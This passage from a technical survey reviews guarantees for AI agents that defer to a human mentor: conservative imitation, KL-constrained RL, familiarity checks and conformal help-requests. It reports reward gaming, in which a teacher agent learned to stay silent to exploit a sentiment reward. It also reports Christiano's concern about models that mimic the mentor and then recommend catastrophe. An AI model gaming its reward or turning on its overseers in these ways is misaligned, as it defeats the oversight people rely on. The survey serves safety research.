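It also seems right that a sensible algorithm would have no reason to turn the radiators off unless some plausible hypothesis predicted a benefit from doing so. But this is an argument about how typical algorithms behave, and it does not follow from the bound.

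A stronger guarantee may not be possible. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that in some multi-step tasks where part of the environment is adversarial, any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. Comparing the agent with V\* instead avoids that result.

### Traps and mentors

In all these theorems, the agent faces the same hypothesis in every round or episode, so no mistake can permanently lower the reward it can earn. Partial hypotheses do not solve the problem of the two unlabelled valves. Buildings A and B are hypotheses whose credal sets have one member each, so the proof that no algorithm does well in both still applies. Kosoy and Pathak's learner would be dangerous here because it deliberately tries actions for which it has no prediction.

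A partial hypothesis can produce the right decision if it includes the mentor. Suppose the program's only hypothesis is that one of the valves cracks the boiler and the caretaker knows which. If saving the boiler is worth 1, the worst-case expected value is 0 for choosing either valve, 0.5 for tossing a coin, and 1 − c for calling the caretaker, where c is the penalty for calling. The program therefore calls whenever c is below 0.5.

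This protection can disappear when the program has a second hypothesis, that the left valve is safe. Suppose it gives this hypothesis probability p and averages the worst-case values under the two hypotheses, weighted by probability. Opening the left valve is then worth p, so the program opens it whenever p exceeds 1 − c. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.02, the program opens the valve, and the boiler's safety depends on the second hypothesis being true. To prevent this, the program would have to take the worst case over its hypotheses as well as within each one.

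If rounds are independent and there are few actions, a mentor can be treated as one more action, and the Exp3 guarantee applies. For worlds with traps, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* studies agents that defer, and Kosoy's 2019 theorem bounds the regret of one such agent, but only under realizability. A guarantee that combines partial hypotheses, traps and a mentor is so far only a proposal. Proving it would require some claim about the mentor that stays true however the rest of the world behaves, for instance that the mentor never opens a valve when doing so would be fatal.

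## Modelling the mentor instead of the world

An agent that only copies its mentor does not need a hypothesis about the world. The heating program only has to predict what the caretaker would do after a given record of readings and settings, because the building itself supplies the next reading. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a deferring agent whose hypothesis class contains only models of the mentor. The paper's proofs assume that the mentor's true policy is in that class. Earlier proofs about imitation required an environment that restarts, but the paper's proofs also cover environments that never do.

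### One step of the imitator

The imitator updates its posterior only when the mentor acts. It selects the leading mentor-models with the rule that Bengio and colleagues later used in their guardrail. A smaller α keeps more models. The probability that the imitator takes a given action is the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action, and it asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

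Suppose the program has three models of what the caretaker does on a mild evening.

| Mentor-model | Posterior | Boiler low | Boiler off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.05, all three models stay. The program sets the boiler low with probability 0.6, switches it off with probability 0.1, and calls the caretaker with probability 0.3. With α = 0.2, the third model would drop out and the chance of a call would fall to 0.2. If the program calls and the caretaker switches the boiler off, the posterior becomes about 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21.

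Now suppose one model gives a 0.99 probability that the caretaker opens the left valve, and another gives a 0.99 probability that the caretaker opens the right valve. The lowest probability for each valve is 0.01, so the program calls 98% of the time. This calculation doesn't require any information about what either valve does.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the imitator's prior probability for the mentor's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that policy always stays among the leading models, for the same reason that the truth's posterior rarely falls far in the precedent theorem. While it stays there, the imitator is never more likely than the mentor to choose a given action itself, so it never chooses an action that the mentor would never take, even if every other leading model assigns that action a high probability.

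The second theorem limits the questions. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

If the mentor acted at every step, the leading models' predictions would converge quickly enough for the squares of the leftover probability to have a finite sum. But the imitator sees the mentor's choice only with probability θ, and this extra factor of θ turns the squares into cubes. Because the sum of the cubes is finite, the chance of asking tends to zero, although the total number of questions may still grow without limit, at a rate of up to T^(2/3) over T steps.

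The main theorem concerns any event B in the first t steps. Let p be its probability if the mentor made every choice, and let x = t²s/(27p). The probability that B happens under the imitator, with the true model among the leaders throughout, is at most

t²s / [ ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)) ]³.

This theorem also requires *fairness*, meaning that the world and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

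The bound tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. One reason is that asking the caretaker changes how likely each action is. If the second model in the table is true, the caretaker alone would set the boiler low with probability 0.7, but the program and caretaker together do so with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81. Each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by up to 1 + θ, and these increases compound over many steps.

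Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it learned how an employee picks restaurants for three clients. The imitator considered 3¹² = 531,441 possible mentor-models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. A client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked the mentor 487 times on average and no client quit. If the models started with equal probabilities, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the actual sum of θ³ cannot have been much above 487. The main theorem would keep an event's probability below 1% here only if p were below about 10 to the power −10²⁰. It therefore gives no useful protection against an event the mentor would cause once in a billion runs. The protection against things the mentor would never do is much stronger, because it does not depend on this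 formula.

### The price of an unlikely mentor

Since α has to be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether this can be improved, and they have no general method for estimating w, which the designer needs to set α.

Some dependence on 1/w is unavoidable. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post announcing the result, Paul Christiano described a case with N equally likely mentor-models and N decisions. At every decision one model predicts differently from all the others, and at one unknown decision that model is right. The imitator has to ask the mentor every time, so the number of questions grows as 1/w. Christiano was concerned about models that behave like the mentor until a well-chosen moment and then recommend something catastrophic. If the true model takes 100 bits more to describe than such a model,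 around 2¹⁰⁰ of them could rank ahead of it in the prior.

Cohen replied that most wrong models would make mistakes early, and that many would fail at the same moments, so one answer could eliminate a large share of them. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. That seems likely for models that are merely inaccurate, but less convincing for the models Christiano had in mind, which make no early mistakes. Cohen agreed that the argument would be hard to formalize.

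### If no mentor-model is right

The imitator can freeze the bypass just as the threshold learner did. If every mentor-model has the caretaker opening the bypass below a single threshold temperature, they all predict that the caretaker will open it at −18 °C, and the probability of asking is zero. The real caretaker would keep it shut. Because the imitator learns only from the caretaker's own choices, it can repeat this mistake on every such night without getting evidence that it is wrong.

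Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will never match a real mentor exactly. They find it plausible, but do not prove, that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation in the class rarely causes it. The bypass shows that the best approximation on ordinary nights may be a poor one on the night that matters.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much misspecification can harm an imitator that learns from complete demonstrations and never asks the mentor for more. The standard method picks the model that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. When the mentor's policy is in the model class, this method has an error bound that does not depend on the number of steps H. When the policy is missing, the squared error can grow to H times that of the best model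 in the class. Over 10,000 steps, the method can choose a model that loses a large fixed share of the reward even when another model in the class would lose at most 1%.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues give a method whose squared error stays within a constant factor of the best possible, but it compares entire sequences under pairs of models, which is impractical for large classes. They also prove that no method that fits the steps one at a time can avoid the factor of H in the worst case, although their example involves very little misspecification. For one family of simple models with two possible actions, an algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K in polynomial time for any fixed K, but the computation grows quickly with K.

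Paired copies, which made pessimism over world-models safe without realizability, can help here too. Each mentor-model gets a copy that behaves identically except that it is never the first to cause some event E, such as opening the bypass below −15 °C. Each copy starts with 1/1024 of its original's probability. Until E happens, the mentor's choices can only raise a copy's probability relative to its original's. With three pairs, at least one copy therefore always has at least 1/3075 of the posterior. If α is below that, a copy is always among the leading models, and the imitator never causes E first. As before, the designer has to list E in advance.

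### Staying close to an imitated policy

Imitation also serves to restrain agents that pursue reward. Developers of language models commonly train them for reward while penalizing departures from a *base policy*, a model trained to predict human text. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(agent's probability / base policy's probability) over the agent's actions. If an agent always takes an action that the base policy would take with probability 1 in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats.

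*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can fail when the base policy is only a learned imitation. Suppose the caretaker never opens the left valve, while the imitation opens it with probability 0.005. The imitation is excellent, since the caretaker's divergence from it is only about 0.005. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the caretaker.

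Their theorem shows that a Bayesian imitation is especially permissive in new situations. The imitation is a mixture of all computable mentor-models, with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. For every mentor-model, there is another that behaves identically until E and then pursues maximum reward. Like the copies in the precedent theorem, the second model keeps a fixed share of the first's probability until E happens. That share is 2^(−Δ), where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe E, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a constant. An agent can therefore switch to a policy with near-maximal reward after E while diverging from the imitation by at most Δ bits over its lifetime. If Δ is 30, that limit is about 21 nats, however strongly the real mentor would object.

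In the precedent theorem, one copy that predicts disaster is enough to stop the agent, but here the agent can amplify the probability it gets from a single copy that permits an action. When the reward function is flawed, near-maximal reward may be what the designers hoped to prevent.

More training data barely helps, because the agent can imitate the base policy without penalty while it waits for something simple and new to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

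### The teacher who stopped talking

To test for this effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an openly released language model, generated the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by another model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's architecture enforced a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

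With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start and little afterwards, because after a few silent turns the base policy predicts more silence. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, that budget should exclude behaviour much rarer than one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you."

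They also had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base policy to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. When they doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the 20-nat agent was silent in an even larger share of its turns.

This is good evidence that an agent can easily push an imitation into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would rarely show. It does not test the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, and because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator.

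The proposed remedy is to use the conservative imitator as the base policy. Its probabilities are never higher than the mentor's as long as the true mentor-model is among the leaders, so any agent within b nats of it is also within b nats of the mentor. If the first model in the table is the true one, a policy that always switches the boiler off is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats from the mentor. That policy is only 1.7 nats from the posterior average, which gives the action a probability of 0.19, but it is the full 2.3 nats from the conservative imitator.

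When the leading models disagree too much, there may be no course of action that fits the budget, and the agent then has to ask for help. This remedy again depends on realizability, and nobody has a practical way to compute the remedy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

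### Is a caretaker simpler than a building?

The mentor is clearly easier to model than the world in one respect. As Cohen points out in the post, an imitator can be larger than the mentor it models, so it does not have to model a world that contains it. The computer in the boiler room may warm the thermometer in ways that no model predicts, but an imitator takes the reading as given. Limescale that neither the caretaker nor the program can detect does not affect the caretaker's choices, so a mentor-model can ignore it.

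However, people respond to the world, and predicting their response to something new may require much of what they know about the world. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, agree that an imitator must understand the outside world, because humans are part of it. But it does not need a model of how its own actions affect that world. This removes a large part of the problem, but in the case of the frozen bypass, the program still has to know how the caretaker thinks about ice.

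The mentor may also know things that the program cannot observe. Suppose the caretaker visits many buildings, reads a label beside the valves and always opens the correct one, which is the left valve in half of them. A program that cannot see the labels will learn that the caretaker opens each valve half the time. This is the correct probability given the program's data, so all its leading models may assign it. If they do, the program chooses a valve without calling the caretaker and is wrong half the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case because fairness fails. Opening the left valve is safe when the caretaker chooses it but not when the program does. Realizability of the mentor is therefore a weaker requirement than realizability of the world only if the program can observe everything the mentor's choices depend on.

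### The mentor's level as a ceiling

An imitator that works perfectly performs about as well as its mentor. It can take over most of the mentor's work at any hour, but it also copies the mentor's habits and mistakes. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast such an imitator with their own reward-maximizing agent.

The same ceiling is also the main reason to expect safety. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. A reward-seeking agent tied to the conservative imitator could outperform its mentor by choosing the mentor's rarer good ideas more often. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from this approach but note that it may rule out more radical improvements.

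## Similarity between situations in place of a world-model

The imitator opens the bypass at −18 °C because its mentor-models all agree, and it never compares that night with the nights on which the caretaker gave advice. The agent that Plaut and colleagues introduced in 2024 makes this comparison. It learns the mentor's policy without modelling how the world responds to its actions. It follows that policy in situations close to ones where the mentor has already answered, and asks the mentor in all others. The 2024 paper proves that such an agent can avoid catastrophe, and the 2025 paper proves that it can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with traps.

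### Advice borrowed from a nearby situation

Each situation s is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each feature, such as the outdoor temperature or the pressure in the pipes. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if the agent takes action a. *Local generalization* is the assumption that, for some number L and all situations s and s′,

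| μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′)) | ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Using the advice from s′ in s raises the probability of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between s and s′. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, the increase is at most 0.02.

Both terms on the left concern the same situation s, so the condition holds automatically if the mentor would give the same advice in s and s′. It is restrictive only where the advice changes. At the temperature where the caretaker switches from opening the bypass to shutting it, the two choices must be almost equally safe.

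Plaut and colleagues derive local generalization from a more familiar condition. If the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance and the mentor always picks the safest action, then local generalization holds with 2L in place of L. The constant doubles because the proof compares s with s′ and then s′ with s, and safety can change by up to L times the distance in each comparison.

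The agent never observes μ. People can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was.

### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the program has two actions, opening and shutting the bypass. The designer sets the number of steps T, the expected number of random calls k, and a familiarity threshold ε. The program starts with an empty record of advice and a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates the whole class. It gives the candidates equal weights, and at every step it does the following.

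1. It reads the situation and adds up the weights of the candidates that would open the bypass. If they hold 70% of the total, the program proposes opening with probability 0.7 and shutting with probability 0.3.
2. It finds the nearest situation in its record where the caretaker chose the proposed action.
3. If that situation is more than ε away, or if there is none, the program calls the caretaker, follows the advice, and adds the situation and the advice to the record.
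4. Otherwise it carries out its own proposal.
5. In either case, with probability k/T it also uses the caretaker's answer to score the candidates, making a call for this purpose if necessary. It divides the weight of every candidate that gave a different answer by e, about 2.7, and rescales the weights.

The calls in step 3 cannot replace the random ones because they come from unfamiliar situations, which would bias the estimate of how often each candidate is wrong. A random call is equally likely at every step, whatever the situation and the proposal. If k/T is 1/10, ten times the number of errors found on random calls is an unbiased estimate of the total.

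On a familiar night, the program carries out its own proposal even if a random call has just shown that the caretaker disagrees. Following the caretaker would be wiser in practice, but the proof doesn't require it.

Suppose that every candidate opens the bypass below a single threshold, and that the coldest night on which the caretaker has opened it was −9 °C. At −18 °C the program proposes opening it with certainty. But the closest recorded night on which the caretaker opened it was nine degrees warmer, so the program calls the caretaker, who keeps it shut. Because the program calls based on this difference in temperature, it does not need to detect that all the candidates are wrong about this night.

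More generally, whenever the agent acts on its own, its action matches advice the mentor gave in a situation at most ε away. By local generalization, the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step is at most Lε below the mentor's. This argument does not require the mentor's policy to be in the class.

### Why similarity is not enough

Limiting the harm from each mistake is useful only if there are few mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an agent must keep asking for help or face almost certain catastrophe. This holds even with local generalization, and even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

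Suppose one feature ranges from 0 to 1, and we divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. A coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action is safe throughout the section. The wrong one is safe at the edges, but with L = 1 its risk rises to 1/20,000 in the middle and averages 1/40,000. Both actions are safe at every boundary, so advice about one section gives no information about the next.

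Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over the range and asks 100 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 495,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−12.4), or four in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

With a million sections, the peak risk would be so low that an agent that was wrong every time would still have a probability of about 0.6 or more of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. This is possible whenever the share of steps the agent spends asking falls to zero, and the chance of survival then falls to zero too.

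The mentor in this example may change its advice thousands of times along a single scale. The positive results exclude such mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class whose complexity is limited in one of two senses.

- The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the rules that open the bypass below some threshold. If this dimension is finite, the theorems also require that no set of situations is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution.
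- The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the situations can force on the best learner. If it is finite, the theorems allow any sequence of situations. For thresholds it is infinite.

The agent also needs local generalization, even when the mentor is simple. Suppose the caretaker opens the bypass only within one narrow range of temperatures, and a single wrong choice is fatal. Rules of this kind have a VC dimension of only 2. But an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps will probably never ask about a temperature in that range, and the 2024 paper proves that it then almost certainly makes a fatal mistake in the long run.

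### From few mistakes to high reward

If both assumptions hold, the total danger the agent adds compared with the mentor falls to zero as T grows, which is a stronger result than a falling average. This is possible because the designer chooses ε and k to suit T, so an agent meant to run longer has to be more careful from the start.

Plaut and colleagues prove their 2025 results through three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. They set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With a million steps (T) and two features (n), ε is 0.01 and k is 100,000.

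The easiest problem is predicting the mentor's action when the correct answer arrives after every step. If the mentor's policy is in a class with Littlestone dimension d, a standard algorithm makes at most d mistakes. If the class has VC dimension d, the number of mistakes is of order d log T + 1/σ. The first reduction replaces feedback after every step with random calls, which multiplies the bound on mistakes by at most T/k, or 10 in this case.

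The second reduction adds the familiarity check, which limits the loss from each mistake to Lε. With L = 1 and d = 1, ten mistakes with a loss of 0.01 each add up to 0.1, ignoring any logarithmic factor.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never observes μ, it behaves the same way whatever μ is, and the bound on danger holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore let μ describe the probability of reaching some set of situations next, instead of the probability of avoiding catastrophe. They assume that borrowed advice changes any such probability by at most L times the distance.

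The agent can earn less than the mentor in two ways. It may act worse than the mentor would in the same situation, or its earlier actions may have led it to worse situations than the mentor would have reached. At every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of situations is lower than the mentor's by at most the total from the second reduction, so over T steps, worse situations reduce its reward by at most T times that total. With a total of 0.1, the agent can lose up to about 100,000 units of reward out of a possible million. The comparison is between the agent's reward along its own history and the mentor's along the mentor's history, so if the agent cracks the boiler, the reward it loses at every later step also counts.

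### The cost of dimension

The bounds on the number of questions and on lost reward both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). These are the figures for a million steps, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Features (n) | Threshold ε | Random calls | Calls in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 285,000 |

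The last column depends on how many points fit into the space with more than ε between them. For n features, this number is of order (D/ε)ⁿ, where D is the greatest distance between any two situations. Doubling D multiplies the figure for ten features by 1,024, and the bound then exceeds the number of steps. A wrong proposal can also trigger a call close to an earlier one. This count doesn't include such calls, but the limit on mistakes bounds their number.

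These figures improve on the 2024 paper, where the number of questions grew as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), or about 251,000 for two features and 720,000 for ten. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko reached the same exponent in 2012 for lost reward in worlds where every error is recoverable. Irreversible errors therefore do not worsen the exponent if a mentor is available. Covering the space requires many questions, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded advice could reduce the number considerably.

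The bound on danger is also weak over realistic numbers of steps. With constants again set to 1, the added danger over a million steps is at most 0.1 for two features and 0.53 for ten if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. If it has only a finite VC dimension, the bound contains a factor of log T and exceeds 1 for both two and ten features, so it guarantees nothing. For two features, the bound falls below 1 after about 24 million steps, which would take 2,750 years for a program that acts once an hour. For ten features, it falls below 1 after about 10⁴⁴ steps.

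The length of the candidate list is another obstacle. In the 2024 paper, approximating a class of VC dimension d to within one part in a million can take (41 million)^d policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

For a single feature, the 2024 paper has a second algorithm that needs no list of policies. It divides the temperature scale into narrow buckets, queries the mentor once in each bucket that comes up, and reuses that answer within the bucket. After using a bucket often enough, it splits the bucket in half and queries the mentor again in the half that has no answer yet. Mistakes can occur only in buckets where the mentor's advice changes, and those buckets keep shrinking.

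Suppose the temperature scale has length 1 and each bucket starts with a width of 1/31,623. Over a million steps, the algorithm asks at most 158,000 questions and adds at most 0.002 × L × K to the danger, where K is the number of temperature ranges in which the advice is constant. The caretaker shuts the bypass on mild nights, opens it on cold ones and shuts it on extremely cold ones, so K is 3 and the bound on the added danger is 0.006 for L = 1. This bound holds for any sequence of temperatures, and the designer doesn't have to know L or K.

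### What replaces a correct world-model

The main theorems require no knowledge of how the boiler or the pipes behave. In place of realizability of the world, they assume the following:

- a measure of similarity that satisfies local generalization, so that it separates safe uses of old advice from unsafe ones
- exact distances between situations
- full observation of everything that the mentor's advice and the results depend on
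- a mentor's policy inside a known class of limited complexity.

If the mentor's policy is outside the class, each mistake is still limited to Lε, but the number of mistakes no longer has a guaranteed limit. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, 100 mistakes raise the bound on danger to 1. Full observation fails if the caretaker reads a label that the program cannot see, or if limescale builds up without affecting any reading. Either way, the program can treat a dangerous situation as familiar.

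The similarity measure is harder to assess, and Plaut and colleagues discuss it with a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are otherwise alike. But suppose a doctor leaves the smaller spot alone and orders a biopsy for the larger one, and skipping this biopsy would lower the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.99 to 0.79. Local generalization then requires an L of at least 2 per millimetre. If the same changes in advice and risk occur between 3.00 and 3.01 mm, L must be at least 20 per millimetre.

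The agent behaves the same way in all these cases, because its threshold depends on T and n but not on L. If sizes are measured in millimetres and the agent runs for a million steps, an agent with two features has a threshold of 0.01 and asks about the 3.1 mm spot. An agent with ten features has a threshold of 0.28, so it may reuse the advice for the 3 mm spot and skip the biopsy.

Plaut and colleagues reply that if the risk does jump at 3 mm, a more nuanced encoding would place the two spots far apart. That would restore the assumption, but whoever builds the encoding has to know that something important changes at 3 mm. They add that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest recorded situation, not the encoding or L, but the distances must still come from an encoding that satisfies local generalization.

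A suitable measure of similarity between situations is a weaker requirement than a correct world-model, since the designer has to know only where a change of advice matters, not what happens next. A designer who suspects spot size in particular can stretch that one scale tenfold, but this leads to roughly ten times as many calls in unfamiliar situations. Stretching all ten scales as a precaution would multiply the bound on those calls by 10¹⁰.

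Exact distances are a strong assumption for systems that learn their own features. Li and colleagues tested a standard distance-based detector on four image classifiers. The detector's score rose by more than ten percentage points on average when it used only the features that best separated familiar images from one particular kind of new image. But choosing these features requires examples of the new images, and in one classifier the features that worked best for one kind made the detector worse at finding others. The best measure of distance therefore depends on which kinds of new input the system will encounter.

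### Does novelty detection bring self-diagnosis back?

The familiarity check saved the bypass although every candidate policy was wrong, so to this extent the guarantee avoids self-diagnosis.

However, an agent with a bad measure of similarity cannot discover the fault. Suppose that tonight is close to a recorded night under one encoding and far from every recorded night under another. The agent never observes μ, so it cannot tell from its data which encoding satisfies local generalization. Random calls can reveal that the caretaker's advice changes between two similar nights, but not how much the change matters. The designer therefore has to get the encoding right in advance.

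Learning to recognize novelty from familiar examples also requires assumptions, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) sets out necessary conditions for it. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method can do it in general, even if familiar and new inputs never overlap and however many examples the learner uses. It is possible if the two kinds of input always lie more than some fixed distance apart. If the familiar inputs also stay within a region of limited size, the number of examples needed has an upper limit that holds in every case.

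Plaut and colleagues' agent has an easier task, because it doesn't have to work out where familiar inputs end. It asks about any input more than ε from its record, even if the input is harmless, so it makes extra calls.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that relies on familiarity and has no mentor. The agent can follow an existing policy, which may have arbitrarily bad results far from familiar inputs, or do nothing and receive a reward of 0. It tries the policy only within a trusted distance of a familiar point, and stops using it wherever the evidence already shows harm. If inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret tends to zero, although the bound again grows exponentially with the number of features. But if every input is far from the familiar point, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent cannot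 safely find out whether the policy works there. The guarantee also requires that doing nothing is safe, which is not true in the case of the two valves because the program must open one.

An imitator can also decide when to stop without measuring distances between situations. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train an imitator on complete demonstrations from one environment, plus recordings from a new environment that show the situations the mentor met but not the mentor's actions. The imitator follows one policy that fits the demonstrations. It checks this policy against a small set of others that also fit, called validators, and stops as soon as any of them gives a different action.

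A few validators are enough, by symmetry. If someone draws 99 validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution, the further policy has at most a 1% chance of being the first of the 100 to disagree. A game-theoretic argument extends this to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the mentor's own.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the policy class, not on the number of features. If the total cost of a run is at most 1, a class of a million deterministic policies and an error of 0.1 require about 1,400 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The mentor's policy should be in the class, but the guarantee weakens only gradually if it is not.

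However, the mentor must already have worked in the new environment. For the bypass, the designers would need temperature records from nights below −15 °C when the caretaker was in charge, though the records need not show whether the bypass was open. Without records from such nights, the validators may all recommend opening the bypass.

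## Deferring by calibration, at random or by standing rule

A program can also call its mentor when its confidence falls below a threshold calibrated on past cases, at random times, or according to a fixed rule. These methods work however wrong the program's model is, but calibration and random checks mainly limit how often the program errs, and a single error can still do serious damage, such as cracking a boiler.

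### A threshold set by past cases

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's confidence into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the designers have records of 99 evenings, none of them used to train the program, on which the caretaker set the boiler to off, low or high. They allow the list to omit the right setting 10% of the time.

1. For each past evening, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the caretaker's choice.
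2. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n cases and a permitted error of ε, the position is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. On a new evening, an option passes if 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.
4. If exactly one option passes, the program carries it out. Otherwise it calls the caretaker.

If the threshold is 0.8, an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to pass. The program acts when its probabilities are 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, and calls when they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

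The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that all orderings of the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely, as they would be if drawn at random from one pool. The score of the right option on the new evening is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The right option fails to pass only if its score is above the 90th smallest of the other 99, which requires a rank of 91 or higher. These are ten of the 100 ranks, so the probability is 10%, and ties can only lower it. If the caretaker always answers correctly, the wrong setting results at most 10% of the time.

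This argument does not depend on the program's hypotheses. A program that has no information and gives each option a probability of 1/3 scores 2/3 every evening, so every option passes and the program always calls.

A confident program is more troublesome. Suppose there are only two options, and the program always gives one of them 0.99 but is wrong on five of the 99 evenings. The 90th smallest score is 0.01, so the program always acts alone, and it meets the 10% limit despite its mistakes. If the designers lower the permitted error to 5%, the threshold rises to 0.99, both options pass, and the program calls every evening. No permitted error rate makes it call only on the evenings when it is wrong, because it is equally confident on all of them.

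### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. In their system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. If a user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, both may pass, and the robot asks which to use.

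In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. The guarantee then covers the entire task, provided new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks and people answer correctly.

KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of its tasks and asked for help at 58% of steps. A method that used the model's uncalibrated probabilities asked at 72% of steps for about the same success rate. Without help, the robot completed only 38% of its tasks. In a kitchen task, Ren and colleagues also tested a language model biased toward certain answer letters. The share of cases needing help rose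 from 67% to 86%, but the plans still met the 85% target. This fits the proof, which implies that a worse model leads to more questions while the error limit stays the same.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) point out that the amount of help a planner requests is a poor measure by itself, because a good planner should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. They count needless questions separately from confident errors. Their planner reasons from similar worked examples before giving its probabilities, which reduces needless questions without affecting the guarantee.

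### From single robots to debating models

Later work keeps the single-option rule but changes who acts and who helps. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses it to choose between an image classifier and several human experts. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three language models that debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The system averages their probabilities and sends the question to a person unless exactly one answer passes.

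The models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 of 4,158 questions. With a permitted error of 5%, the rule flagged 81.9% of these and 31.9% of the questions the models unanimously got right. Results varied greatly by subject. In law, the system sent 93.8% of questions to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous errors, which were so rare that the rule could miss most of them and still stay close to its 5% target. Simple cut-offs on the models' confidence flagged about 80% of unanimous errors, so the main benefits of the conformal rule are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

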